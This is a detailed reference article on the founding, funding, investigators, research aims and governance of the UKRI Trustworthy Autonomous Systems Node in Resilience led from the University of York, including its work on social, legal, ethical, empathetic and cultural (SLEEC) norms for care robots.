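# The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Resilience at York: founding, funding and structure

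## The UK programme and the competition that created the node

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Resilience (the Resilience Node) was a research project of five UK universities. Radu Calinescu, a computer scientist at the University of York, led the project, which began on 1 November 2020 with just over £3 million of public money. It studied autonomous systems, which are software or machines, such as care robots and driverless cars, that sense, decide and act with little or no human control. The University of York, in *£3M awarded to interdisciplinary project to improve socio-technical resilience and trustworthiness* (2020), gave the aim as better "socio-technical resilience", by which Calinescu meant that a system should cope with unforeseen situations and still respect the social, legal, ethical, empathy and cultural norms of the people around it.

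The Resilience node at York was one of six nodes in the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme, a public investment of about £33 million. The other five worked on different themes, and the programme's hub at the University of Southampton coordinated all six. The funders fixed the Resilience node's theme, approximate size and length before they invited bids.

### The funders and the Strategic Priorities Fund

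UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the public body that funds most academic research in the UK. It comprises seven research councils, Research England and the business-innovation agency Innovate UK. One of these councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), ran the TAS programme on UKRI's behalf. The National Audit Office, in *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), put UKRI's total budget at £9.6 billion in 2023–24 and the mean grant from its competitions at £0.5 million in 2022–23. A TAS node received about £3 million, roughly six times that mean.

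The money came from outside EPSRC's ordinary budget. Research councils commit their funds years ahead, and in 2015 the geneticist Paul Nurse argued in a review of the councils that this left little room for new opportunities. To address this, UKRI set up the Strategic Priorities Fund with money from the government's National Productivity Investment Fund, as it explains in *Strategic Priorities Fund*. In its evaluation for UKRI, *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)* (2026), the consultancy Technopolis counted about £831 million for 34 programmes, 15 in a first wave in 2018 and 19 in a second in 2019.

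Research councils and a few public research establishments proposed whole programmes, and a panel chose among them. Before the second wave, the chief scientific advisers of government departments reviewed about 80 potential council bids and settled on 18 priorities, of which 14 reached the final portfolio. The panel had meant to score and rank the bids but relied on discussion instead, and Technopolis judged the process "not particularly transparent".

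TAS was a second-wave programme of the Strategic Priorities Fund. In the evaluation's technical annex, *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026), Technopolis lists EPSRC as the lead and Innovate UK, the Arts and Humanities Research Council and the Science and Technology Facilities Council as partners. The Cabinet Office (on national security), the Ministry of Defence, the Department for Transport and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport also backed the programme.

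EPSRC already had the idea for the programme. Through its Big Ideas initiative, researchers can suggest large new areas of work, and EPSRC keeps developed suggestions in an "Ideas Bank" to draw on when new money appears. In UKRI's *Big Ideas initiative*, EPSRC traces the TAS programme to one such submission but does not name the submitter. Most submissions never lead directly to funding. When one does, its submitter is not guaranteed a grant, because EPSRC awards the grants through open competition. This fits Technopolis's finding that bidders to the Fund, who complained of short deadlines, tended to offer well-developed ideas that were "looking for a home".

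### Two competitions, one for the hub and one for the nodes

UKRI presented its plans to researchers at a one-day "Town Hall" meeting on 18 October 2019, partly so that people from different disciplines could meet and form teams. It then ran two competitions.

The competition for the hub came first. The drone industry association ARPAS-UK circulated the terms in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*. A single hub would receive up to £11.7 million for up to four years from 1 June 2020, and outline bids were due on 12 December 2019. An external panel would read the outlines, and UKRI would invite the best teams to submit full proposals, followed by postal peer review and an interview.

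Southampton won the hub, with King's College London and the University of Nottingham as partners. Sarvapali Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton, led the bid. The university announced the award on 4 June 2020 in *Southampton to lead £12 million platform for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, which rounds up the hub's funding. According to King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022), £4 million of the hub's £11.7 million was for "pump-priming" projects, which are small grants to get new research started. The hub began work later than UKRI had planned. Horizon, a research institute at Nottingham, gives the start as September 2020 in its *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*.

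By the time the hub bids came in, the node competition was under way. The University of Cambridge listed it for its physicists, as *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019), on 12 December, the very day of the hub deadline. The fullest account of the terms is Research Connect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes*, from a funding-information service. UKRI wanted seven nodes, each devoted to one of these topics:

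- trust
- responsibility
- resilience
- security
- functionality
- verifiability (whether anyone can check that a system meets its requirements)
- governance and regulation

Up to £20.5 million was available for the seven nodes, and UKRI expected to contribute about £3 million to each. The grants would run for about 42 months from 1 October 2020. Teams had to submit outline bids by 4 p.m. on 20 February 2020. An external panel would assess these, and only the teams that passed could submit a full proposal.

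UKRI also wanted fundamental research by teams that combined the social sciences and humanities with technical subjects, and it allowed a researcher from any discipline to lead. Each node would be a separate entity but had to work with the hub and the other nodes. Teams had to commit to this before they knew who would run the hub, because they wrote their outlines in the winter of 2019–20, months before Southampton's announcement.

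These terms account for much of the Resilience Node's shape, including its single theme, its £3 million in funding and its mix of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists. Explaining why York's bid beat its rivals would require the reviewers' comments and the panel's ranking. UKRI's announcement of the winners includes neither, and it doesn't give the number of bids.

### Six nodes and the missing seventh

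UKRI announced six nodes in autumn 2020. The trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation reprinted the news on 5 November under the title *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems projects*.

| Node | Lead university | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Bristol | Shane Windsor |
| Governance and regulation | Edinburgh | Subramanian Ramamoorthy |
| Resilience | York | Radu Calinescu |
| Security | Lancaster | Neeraj Suri |
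| Trust | Heriot-Watt | Helen Hastie |
| Verifiability | Leicester | Mohammad Reza Mousavi |

The start date slipped by a month, but the length remained 42 months. Cranfield University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security* gives that node's dates as 1 November 2020 to 30 April 2024 and its funding as £3,011,796.

The programme had six nodes because UKRI made no award on the seventh topic, responsibility. UKRI returned to the subject in February 2021 with a different sort of competition, which offered up to £3 million for as many as four grants of £400,000 to £700,000 each, to run for 30 months from 1 January 2022 (UKRI, 2021). EPSRC led the call with the Arts and Humanities Research Council and the Economic and Social Research Council. Bids were due on 13 May 2021, and interviews followed in September. UKRI wanted methods of designing autonomous systems so that people could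 trace responsibility for a system's decisions and failures, and it told applicants not to propose general work on how to do research responsibly.

UKRI did not say why no responsibility node had won funding, either in its announcement of the six nodes, which did not mention a seventh, or in the 2021 call, which listed six topics as those of the existing nodes. UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2021), a short form that EPSRC staff filled in for the responsibility call, gives no reason either. It records that UKRI had consulted "a varied range of stakeholders" and then taken advice from the programme's Strategic Advisory Board. It is not known whether any team bid for a responsibility node, or how far such a bid got.

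The completion date on the same form is 14 January 2020, but the year is almost certainly a slip for 2021, because the form also mentions a webinar held in November 2020. Read literally, the date would fall five weeks before the outline deadline for nodes and suggest that UKRI had planned separate responsibility grants all along.

The call appears to have funded four responsibility projects, since Responsible AI UK's *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI* describes a meeting of "the four Responsibility project teams" in July 2023. York led one, for which the University of York announced £700,000, the call's maximum for a single grant, in *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities* (2021). Edinburgh led another, with an award of over £559,000, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Project to build trust in autonomous machines*.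 Manchester and Leeds shared a project on *Computational Agent Responsibility*, for which the University of Leeds records £284,918.42 under the same title. That is below the call's minimum award, so it is probably the Leeds share alone. Oxford led the fourth, a study of systems that change over time. Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute, in *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project*, called it "one of three projects" funded under the call, but the count of four is more reliable because it is later and comes from the teams' own meeting.

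Several university pages describe seven nodes. Southampton did so in June 2020, when seven was still the plan, and Horizon's page refers to seven nodes "to be awarded". Other cases are harder to excuse. The Edinburgh Futures Institute listed seven nodes, including responsibility, each with just over £3 million, in *EFI to fund PhD studentship for £3.2m project on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, which reported Edinburgh's own successful bid. King's College London, a partner in the hub, still listed seven at £3 million each on a page dated April 2022. Both descriptions match the wording of the original competition and were probably copied from it. The University of Southampton's project page for the hub gives the number as six, and slides that the TAS Hub (2021) prepared in March 2021 also show six themes. UKRI's list of awards confirms that there were six nodes.

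### Adding up the budget

Published totals for the programme vary. UKRI put the total at £33 million when it announced the nodes and at £33.7 million in the 2021 call. Technopolis put it at £33.9 million, and Research Professional News reported £34 million in *Programme backed by Strategic Priorities Fund aims to 'address key challenges'*. The table compares the original plan and the later arrangement with the two UKRI figures, counting each of the six nodes at £3 million.

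| £ million | Original plan | From February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Nodes | 20.5 (seven) | 18.0 (six) |
| Responsibility grants | none | 3.0 |
| **Sum** | **32.2** | **32.7** |
| Short of £33 million by | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Short of £33.7 million by | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The two arrangements cost nearly the same, since dropping one node freed about £3 million and the responsibility call offered up to £3 million. UKRI appears to have moved the money from one to the other, although in the 2021 call it named only the Strategic Priorities Fund as the source. Using the security node's exact figure for all six nodes would add only about £70,000 to the later sum. The remaining gap of up to £1 million is unexplained in the calls and announcements, but it could reflect running costs, later awards or loose rounding.

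Nearly every entry in the table is a maximum or an approximation. For example, UKRI could not have awarded the full "up to £3 million" for responsibility within its own limits, because four grants at the maximum of £700,000 come to £2.8 million. A grant announcement is firmer evidence than a call because it reports a decision, but it also comes before the spending. The grants' final accounts would show what the universities actually spent.

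The sums in the calls also understate what the research cost. UK universities price a project at its "full economic cost", which includes direct expenses and a share of buildings, administration and the salaries of permanent staff. UKRI normally pays 80% of that and the university covers the rest, so calls often include the phrase "at 80% fEC", as the hub, node and responsibility calls all did. The rule is still in use. CRANE (2026), an EPSRC-funded research programme, recently invited pilot projects with a full economic cost of up to £62,500, of which it would pay £50,000.

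UKRI described the £3 million for a TAS node as its own contribution. Since that was 80% of the full cost, the full cost was about £3.75 million, and the universities in the team had to cover about £750,000 between them. On the same basis, the £32.2 million that UKRI first set aside for the hub and seven nodes would have supported research with a full cost of just over £40 million.

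## The Resilience Node's grant, universities and investigators

The University of York announced on 19 October 2020 that it had won the grant, which it said would fund 13 investigators and seven postdoctoral researchers from 1 November. They worked at five universities: York, Sheffield, Lancaster, Southampton and the Open University. Investigators are established academics who normally give a project part of their time, while postdoctoral researchers usually work on one full time. The team worked in computer science, engineering, law, mathematics, philosophy and psychology.

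### The sum and the grant number

The public announcements give only a rounded figure of over £3 million. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* gives no sum for any single node and names only the six leaders, misspelling Calinescu's name. Cranfield University gives an exact sum for the security node's grant, which was only slightly above £3 million. York's grant may have been too, but the security node's figure can't be used as York's.

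York's computer science department reissued the announcement three days later, and Sheffield posted the same text under the title *Professor Sanja Dogramadzi*. The versions agree on every figure because they share one source, so their agreement is not extra evidence.

None of the partners has published how they divided the money. RoboStar, a York-based group that works on software engineering for robots, published the headline *£6M awarded to interdisciplinary projects on verification and resilience of autonomous systems*. The £6M is the combined total awarded to two nodes in which its members took part. RoboStar's own share must have been much smaller, since each node also had to pay for teams at other universities.

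The grant number is almost certainly EP/V026747/1. Two papers print it beside the node's full name: *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) and *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), by Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues. It is also one of seven EPSRC grants listed in the acknowledgements of *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022), a joint paper from across the programme. Six of the seven grant numbers begin EP/V026 and probably belong to the six nodes.

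Southampton's list of research projects gives a different grant number, EP/V005332/1, which is also in the web address of the project's page. Southampton calls the project REASON, short for "REsilient Autonomous SOcio-cyber-physical ageNts", but the aims and partner universities are the Resilience Node's. The number could belong to an earlier stage of the application, such as the outline bid, though Southampton doesn't explain it. The number in the papers is the better one for tracing the grant, because researchers cite it to tell the funder which award paid for the work.

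### Radu Calinescu

Calinescu specialises in formal methods, which use mathematics to describe exactly what software should do and to prove whether it does. He applies them to self-adaptive systems, which change their own settings or plans as conditions change. Ordinary testing doesn't suit these systems well, because a tester can't try every form they might later take.

Calinescu studied computer science in Iași, Romania, and took his doctorate at Oxford. University of York's *Prof Radu Calinescu* lists him as a senior research officer at Oxford in 2008–09 and a lecturer at Aston University from 2009 to 2012, when he moved to York as a senior lecturer. By October 2020 he was a Reader, a rank just below professor. University of Sheffield's *Dr Radu Calinescu*, a biography from his time as Reader, credits him with over 120 papers and with helping to found the working group behind an engineering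 guide to verifying autonomous systems.

The same biography describes him as leader of the "Safety of AI" theme in the £12 million Assuring Autonomy International Programme. This was a partnership between York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity. It supported research on how to show that robots and AI systems are safe enough to use. The partnership dates from 2017 and continues as a research centre funded to 2028, according to the foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*.

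*Dr Radu Calinescu* lists several other projects that Calinescu was working on at about the same time, including one on verifying robots under uncertainty, one on sharing control of cars between drivers and software, and one on using several robots to inspect nuclear fusion equipment. He therefore came to the node with experience of both single machines and groups of them. These projects were mostly about safety and correctness, so the node needed colleagues from other fields to cover law, ethics and culture.

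York later called him Professor Calinescu on its undated page about the node, *Resilient autonomous systems*, so he was promoted after October 2020, apparently while the grant was running.

### Socio-technical resilience and SLEEC norms

On that page, York defines resilience as a system's ability to "avoid, withstand, recover from, adapt, and evolve" when faced with uncertainty, change and disruption. Socio-technical resilience adds Calinescu's condition about respecting people's norms.

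The two requirements can conflict. If a care robot loses a sensor and compensates by switching on a camera in the user's bathroom, it has recovered in the technical sense but invaded the user's privacy. A system with more freedom to improvise has more ways to do this kind of harm.

The node called these norms SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathy ("empathetic" in later papers) and cultural. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues explained the five in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (2022), using the example of dignity in adult care. All eight authors worked at York, including Calinescu, the computer scientist Ana Cavalcanti, the lawyer TT Arvind and the philosopher Alan Thomas.

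| Type of norm | What dignity requires | What a care robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Respect for the person's identity | Use the title the person prefers, such as Dr or Rabbi |
| Legal | Privacy and independence | Keep personal information confidential unless the person permits disclosure |
| Ethical | Choice about care | Let people make their own tea if they want to |
| Empathetic | Compassion, and a chance to use one's abilities | Leave doors open so that the person can move about |
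| Cultural | Support for a religious way of life | Help with religious clothing as part of the care routine |

The categories overlap, and Townsend and colleagues did not try to draw sharp lines between them. Empathy differs from the others because they regarded it as a human capacity that designers need and did not expect to build it into a machine. They called their method a proof of concept and acknowledged that it left aside many practical difficulties. They also doubted that discussion would settle every dispute about values, since it can reveal deeper disagreement than people expected.

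Turning such principles into instructions is harder than the table suggests. Calinescu and colleagues worked through the case of a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The robot came from a separate project called ALMI, but the paper credits the node among its funders. Two of the robot's rules were as follows:

- If the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
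- If the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes. If the user does not agree to this, do not call during those four minutes.

The second rule protects the user's right to refuse help. Each rule is reasonable alone, but it can be impossible to obey both. If the user falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later, the first rule requires a call by the third minute and the second forbids one until the fourth. Software that checks pairs of rules can find this conflict.

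A different kind of check, of all the rules together, reveals a worse fault. An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the second rule would stop the robot from calling for help when help matters most. To repair both faults, the researchers cut the ban to one minute and applied it only when the user is responsive. The robot then needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person answers.

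This example shows why the node needed such a mix of people. A lawyer or philosopher can explain why consent matters but may not notice that deadlines clash. An engineer could find the clash but still have no basis for deciding which rule should give way.

### The people at the five universities

York's announcement quoted Calinescu and one professor from each of the other four universities. Other sources are needed to identify the rest of the York team.

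Ana Cavalcanti, who leads work on robot software with RoboStar, was to develop notations for resilience requirements that were precise and easy to use. An engineer can write "the robot should call for help promptly" in English, but software can't check this until someone defines what counts as a call and how long "promptly" is. The rules for the home-care robot are written in a small formal language of this kind, and Cavalcanti co-wrote the 2026 paper that sets them out. According to RoboStar, she also led York's part in the verifiability node with Jim Woodcock.

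Julie Wilson represented mathematics. The University of York's *Funding for improving the socio-technical resilience and trustworthiness of autonomous systems* (2020) reports that she was involved in the project but does not describe her planned work.

York's announcement mentioned law and philosophy but named no one from either field. FindAPhD's *Ethical, Legal and Social Norms for Resilient Autonomous Systems*, a spring 2021 advertisement for a PhD student, names Thomas and Arvind as supervisors. Arvind helped to found York Law School in 2007. He works mainly on private, public and commercial law, but University of York's *TT Arvind* also lists AI and autonomous systems among the topics on which he supervises students.

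The PhD student was to start in October 2021 with three years of funding and choose a topic on the social, legal or ethical side of the node's work. The advertisement does not give the source of the money, so the studentship may have been funded in addition to the £3 million. *Isobel Standen* describes Standen's philosophy PhD at York, which was part of the node and supervised by Thomas and Calinescu. She studied what current ideas about common sense could contribute to the design of socially responsible machines. She may well have held the advertised place, although she does not list Arvind as a supervisor.

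Sanja Dogramadzi, a professor of medical robotics with expertise in safe interaction between people and machines, was Sheffield's lead. She planned to study how a system copes with uncertainty, inside itself and in its surroundings, and how it can get help from people or other machines. This broadens the idea of resilience, because a robot that detects when it can't manage a task and calls a nurse may be more resilient than one that keeps trying alone. Dogramadzi also intended to build demonstrators with Sheffield's Advanced Manufacturing Research Centre, hoping industry would adopt the results sooner.

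At Lancaster, which also led the security node, the social psychologist Mark Levine studied group identity. He wanted to know how robots affect relations between groups of people, and he argued that developers must identify a community's social and cultural rules before they can write them into a system's requirements. His psychology colleague Anastasia Kordoni probably worked on the Resilience Node too. The university's research directory lists her as a member of the TAS Hub from 2021 to 2024, but her entry links to the Resilience Node's website.

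Bashar Nuseibeh of the Open University worked on adaptive systems and on requirements engineering, which involves establishing what a system must do before anyone builds it. The two subjects are connected because a system that changes itself after a fault may no longer meet its original requirements. Nuseibeh aimed to build systems that could adapt as faults and uncertainties came to light.

Southampton, which ran the programme's hub, contributed human factors, the study of how people interact with equipment, each other and their surroundings. Neville Stanton spoke for this work in 2020, but the University of Southampton's *REsilient Autonomous SOcio-cyber-physical ageNts (REASON)* now lists Katie Plant as the lead researcher and doesn't mention him. Plant may have been an investigator from the start or taken over later.

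Nine people can thus be linked to the investigators' work with some confidence: Calinescu, Cavalcanti, Wilson, Arvind, Thomas, Dogramadzi, Levine, Nuseibeh and Stanton. Plant would make ten, leaving three of the 13 unidentified. Ibrahim Habli and Colin Paterson of York, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on SLEEC rules, could be two of them, but researchers often write papers together without being investigators on the same grant. York did not name the seven postdoctoral researchers in its announcement or say how they were divided among the universities.

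A list of investigators would also not show how much each person did. A professor may spend an afternoon a week on a grant or most of a year, and the published accounts do not record anyone's hours.

### From single machines to a patient's journey

The team planned to make individual autonomous systems more resilient first, and then to move on to "systems of systems", in which separate machines and programs work together.

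The home-care robot illustrates the first kind of problem. Calinescu and colleagues imagined a design in which engineers had mistakenly set the robot to finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. Their software checked a model of this design against the rule about falls and found a sequence of events that broke the rule. The user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal, and the robot took more than four minutes to call for help. The engineers could correct such a design before building anything.

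York's example for the second stage was a patient who needs emergency help. A first responder reaches the patient, a hospital admits, treats and discharges them, and they then receive long-term care at home, with autonomous systems supporting every step. York did not assign its partners to particular steps, but their expertise suggests where each would be useful.

At the scene of an accident, a machine is likely to meet conditions its designers did not foresee, and Nuseibeh's work on adaptation deals with this problem. The emergency crew and bystanders also have to accept the machine, which is a question for Levine's social psychology. Human factors matter more in hospital, because staff need to know what a machine is doing and when to take over from it. A robot that touches patients also needs the kind of safe design that Dogramadzi studies.

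Discharge raises legal problems because information about the patient passes from the hospital to whoever provides care at home. Precise notation also helps here, since an instruction such as "call if the patient gets worse" must mean the same thing in the hospital's system and the home robot. Once the patient is home, the questions of dignity and independence in the table above arise in daily life, and they involve philosophy as much as engineering.

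The norms also change along the way. A paramedic may treat an unconscious patient without asking, but a month later the same patient, awake at home, is entitled to refuse help. A system that applied the emergency rule at home would behave wrongly even while working as designed.

The team planned testbeds for its methods at each of the five universities, covering health and social care, emergency response and "multimodal" transport, meaning journeys that combine several kinds of vehicle. York's announcement does not specify which university would test what, apart from Sheffield's planned demonstrators.

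## Governance, joint work and the end of the grant

As principal investigator, the academic who leads a grant, Calinescu was responsible to the Resilience Node's funder, EPSRC, for the node's work. The hub was the node's partner and had its own grant. UKRI expected the nodes to "work closely" with the hub, but each remained a separate project with its own budget.

The hub's limited influence came largely from money and meetings. Stuart Middleton, a Southampton computer scientist on the hub's defence and security committee, set out the hub's plans in slides from March 2021. The hub would run research programmes to "complement and integrate the nodes' research". In one, anyone in the world could suggest a "grand challenge", and the hub, nodes and outside partners would jointly choose which ideas to develop.

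Another was the pump-priming fund, open to any UK research organisation. Middleton expected it to support between 25 and 80 projects over four years, at £50,000 to £150,000 each. Reviews of hub and node research would help set the themes of later calls, so a node could influence what the hub funded. Middleton put the fund at up to £5 million, and King's College London put it at £4 million. Both figures probably describe the same sum, since Middleton was counting the full economic cost and £4 million is 80% of £5 million.

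The Security Node (TAS-S) had an advisory group chaired by Arthur van der Wees of the firm Arthur's Legal, according to *Advisory Group and Hub Liaison* on the node's website. Its members came from universities, companies and EPSRC, and a separate team liaised with the hub. One adviser, Hector Figueiredo of the defence company QinetiQ, also sat on the hub's defence and security committee. It is not known whether the Resilience Node had a similar group. The University of Southampton describes that node's aims and partners but not how the partners ran it.

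### The conditions UKRI attached to its money

The most detailed terms UKRI published for the programme apply to the responsibility grants. These terms are eight conditions, additional to UKRI's standard ones, which it issued in February 2021, three months after the nodes had started.

The universities sharing a grant had to sign a formal collaboration agreement before research began, covering how they would divide resources, who would own any intellectual property and who could exploit it. They then had three months to tell EPSRC that the agreement was in place or explain their progress. Each project also had to stay aligned with the TAS programme, work in "strategic partnership" with the hub and nodes, and name the programme and the Strategic Priorities Fund in its publicity.

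UKRI would agree a spending profile with each project at the start, and the grant holder had to report immediately any departure of more than 5% from the year's planned spending. For a grant of £700,000 spread evenly over 30 months, planned spending would be £280,000 a year and the threshold £14,000. A single researcher starting a few months late could exceed that. UKRI had to approve any change to the profile in writing, and its decision would depend partly on spending across the programme's other grants. The start date was fixed, and UKRI ruled out extensions except in exceptional circumstances in line with the Equality Act 2010, the UK's main law against discrimination. Universities had to cover any overspend.

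Grant holders also had to report to UKRI twice a year on their progress against non-financial targets in the programme's business case. EPSRC could review projects at any time, even after they had finished, and could cut or end funding for any that performed badly. An external Strategic Advisory Board advised UKRI on how to manage the programme and whether it was meeting its objectives. UKRI could invite members of any part of the programme to the board's sessions.

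UKRI applied these conditions in 2021, and the terms York agreed to in 2020 may have differed because the node competition had its own call document. They were probably similar, though, because UKRI attributed the extra requirements to the nature of the Strategic Priorities Fund, which also paid for the nodes, and its monitoring and evaluation plan covered the whole programme. UKRI also wrote in the call that it "will establish" the advisory board, although it had already taken the board's advice in designing the call. The wording may therefore have come from an earlier document, possibly the call for the nodes.

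If the 5% rule did apply to York, the threshold for a £3 million grant spread evenly over 42 months would have been about £43,000 a year, a small margin for a project with seven postdoctoral researchers at five universities.

### The dispute over military use

None of the eight conditions restricted military use of the results. EPSRC did require applicants to complete a section on ethics and would refuse to fund a project if it believed they had overlooked an ethical concern.

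Campaigners wanted firmer controls. In *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities*, Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues (2022) looked for research that might contribute to autonomous weapons, which detect and attack targets without a person approving each strike. They wrote for the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, hosted by the United Nations Association–UK. Working mainly from public information, they examined 13 institutions with links to the Ministry of Defence and arms companies. They found at least 65 relevant projects and judged 17 of them to be higher risk.

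The list includes several parts of the TAS programme. It rates the Functionality Node as higher risk and both the hub and the Governance and Regulation Node as medium risk, and leaves the Trust Node unrated, citing too little information. The Resilience Node is not on the list, and York is not among the 13 institutions. York appears only as a partner in Oxford's responsibility project, which is rated as medium risk.

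Griffiths and colleagues accepted that such projects were not necessarily meant for weapons. They objected that civilian research can be "dual-use", meaning that an army can adapt it, and that universities lacked adequate policies to stop partners or later buyers from doing so. The Functionality Node, for example, studied robot swarms and uncrewed aircraft, and its partners included the defence company Thales and the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory.

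Their ratings are less convincing than the general point. They gave "a project to develop a regulatory framework" as an example of lower-risk research, yet rated the node on governance and regulation one level higher, possibly because their medium category included work that might help to legitimise autonomous weapons.

In August 2021, a year before the findings came out, Southampton told the campaign that it had "consistently, and without exception, refused" to design or develop weapons and had never received funding to work on lethal autonomous weapons. The statement covered the university as a whole and did not mention the hub. Griffiths and colleagues replied that Southampton still lacked controls over what others might do with its research findings, which the statement did not address.

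The hub was open about its interest in defence. It had a committee for the sector, and its 2024 showcase included a talk on using drones "to trailblaze the future of warfare". That supports the campaigners' view that the programme's intended users included the military, though it isn't evidence that any finding was used in a weapon. The campaigners did not make this argument about York, but their reasoning could extend to resilience, since armies also want machines that keep working after damage.

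### A joint paper on specifications

The clearest example of the nodes' joint work is *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, a paper with 15 authors that came out of a workshop at the programme's All Hands Meeting in September 2021. The paper discusses why specifications are so hard to write for autonomous systems. A specification is an exact description of what a system should do, and engineers need one before they can check whether the system does it.

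Driving is one of their examples. The UK's Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to return to the left promptly but not to "cut in". Learners pick up what "cut in" means from an instructor and practice. A driverless car needs a version of this rule that software can interpret, and some description of what other drivers may do, because its safe behaviour depends on theirs.

The paper listed ten challenges for the field. Six came from the workshop's speakers on the themes of the six nodes, one was common to the whole programme, and three were still evolving. For resilience, the challenge was how to specify human behaviour, since a system that relies on people to help it through a disruption has to anticipate what they will do. The paper called it too narrow to treat each human action as a response to a stimulus, and instead used the idea of "joint action", in which people coordinate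 to change something together.

The Resilience Node's influence is also visible in the paper's discussion of emergencies, where rescue teams and autonomous systems have to cooperate under pressure. The paper argues that designers should build in SLEEC requirements from the start because adding them afterwards would be too late. It also discusses security, another node's concern, in the same setting. Agencies in a disaster must share large amounts of data, which requires both encryption and trust between the people sharing it.

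York had no author on the paper. The authors from the node's partners were Mark Levine and Anastasia Kordoni of Lancaster and Bashar Nuseibeh and Amel Bennaceur of the Open University. Five of the 15 authors came from Bristol, which led the Functionality Node. Lancaster was well placed to connect the nodes because it led the Security Node and was a partner in York's. According to Lancaster University's *Trustworthy autonomous systems security node*, the Security Node planned from the outset to share research with the other nodes, including the one on resilience.

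The paper's acknowledgements support the idea of a programme-wide effort. The six EP/V026 grants they credit are almost certainly the nodes' own, because Griffiths and colleagues list the functionality, governance and trust nodes under numbers of that form, and Aarhus University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability* links to another. However, the paper is a roadmap of open problems, in which researchers from different nodes agree on questions and share vocabulary but report no joint experiment or system.

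### The 2024 showcase, DAISY and ASPEN

The TAS programme presented its results at the Institution of Engineering and Technology in London on 5 and 6 March 2024, eight weeks before the nodes were due to finish. The organisers arranged the event by sector, such as health or transport, not by node. TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), the printed programme, therefore gives little information about which grant produced which work, and it never mentions the Resilience Node. Two of the projects shown came from York.

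DAISY, short for Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted A&E Triage, was meant for hospital emergency departments. Triage means deciding which patients need attention first. The project aimed to reduce patient overcrowding and staff overload. Calinescu presented it with his York colleague Ioannis Stefanakos and Ol'Tunde Ashaolu, a doctor from the local hospital trust.

Calum Imrie of York presented ASPEN (Autonomous Systems for Forest Protection), which aimed to detect forest pests and diseases earlier. He also joined a panel on energy and the environment with researchers from Southampton, Nottingham and Lancaster.

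It is not clear who paid for either project. The printed programme lists speakers and aims but no funders. A project's appearance at the showcase is little evidence of who funded it, because the exhibits came from different parts of the research programme. One stall presented research explicitly credited to the Security Node. Another showed Kaspar, a robot for teaching autistic children, whose researchers had joined the research programme through the hub's pump-priming fund. York could have applied to that fund like any other UK university.

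DAISY seems more closely connected to the node than ASPEN does, because Calinescu led both the node and the talk, and the node had planned to work on health care and emergencies. Forests were not among the node's announced test areas, so ASPEN is somewhat more likely to have had separate funding. Both clues are weak, and a funding statement in each project's own papers would be better evidence. Without one, neither project should be counted as a product of the £3 million.

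### When the grant ended

UKRI planned 42-month grants, so a node that began on 1 November 2020 should have finished on 30 April 2024. The records of other TAS grants mostly fit this timetable.

| Grant | End date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience Node | 30 April 2024 | Calculated from the planned length |
| Functionality Node | 30 April 2024 | Griffiths and colleagues |
| Trust Node | 30 April 2024 | Griffiths and colleagues |
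| Governance and Regulation Node | 20 April 2024 | Griffiths and colleagues; probably a slip for 30 April |
| Verifiability Node | 30 April 2024 | Calculated from the 42 months given by Aarhus University |
| Security Node | 30 April 2024 | Cranfield University |
| Security Node | 31 October 2024 | Lancaster University |
| Oxford's responsibility project | 30 June 2024 | Griffiths and colleagues |
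| Hub | 31 July 2024 | Griffiths and colleagues |

Griffiths and colleagues published their dates in September 2022, long before any of these grants finished, so the dates are only planned ones. The nodes were due to end first, then the responsibility projects, and the hub would have three months after the nodes closed to draw the results together.

The Security Node's two end dates are exactly six months apart. Lancaster University's *TAS-S Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node* and the university's other entry for the project both give the later one. EPSRC may have extended the grant. If so, Cranfield either did not update its page or kept the original dates for its own share. TAS-S (2024) published the node's final report in October 2024, which fits the later date, but research teams often finish their reports after their funding ends.

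The responsibility call allowed extensions only in exceptional circumstances. If the Security Node received one, either its circumstances were exceptional or UKRI had set looser terms for the nodes.

None of this establishes the end date for York, because EPSRC could have extended one node and not another. Neither the University of York's *UKRI trustworthy autonomous systems node in resilience* nor Southampton's page on the project gives any dates. Lancaster University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (External organisation)*, the directory entry that links Kordoni to the Resilience Node's website, lists her membership as ending in 2024 but gives no month, so it is consistent with either April or October.

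The grant was therefore due to end on 30 April 2024, but its actual end date is unconfirmed. UKRI's record of the award should show it. A final report like the Security Node's would also help, especially if it covered the team's work in its last months.

### What came afterwards

Responsible AI UK is the closest thing the hub has to a successor. UKRI announced the £31 million programme in 2023, and Sarvapali Ramchurn, the hub's director, leads it. The programme also published the declaration by the four TAS responsibility teams. It began about a year before the hub was due to close, so the two overlapped. These links to the hub and the responsibility projects do not make it a continuation of York's node.

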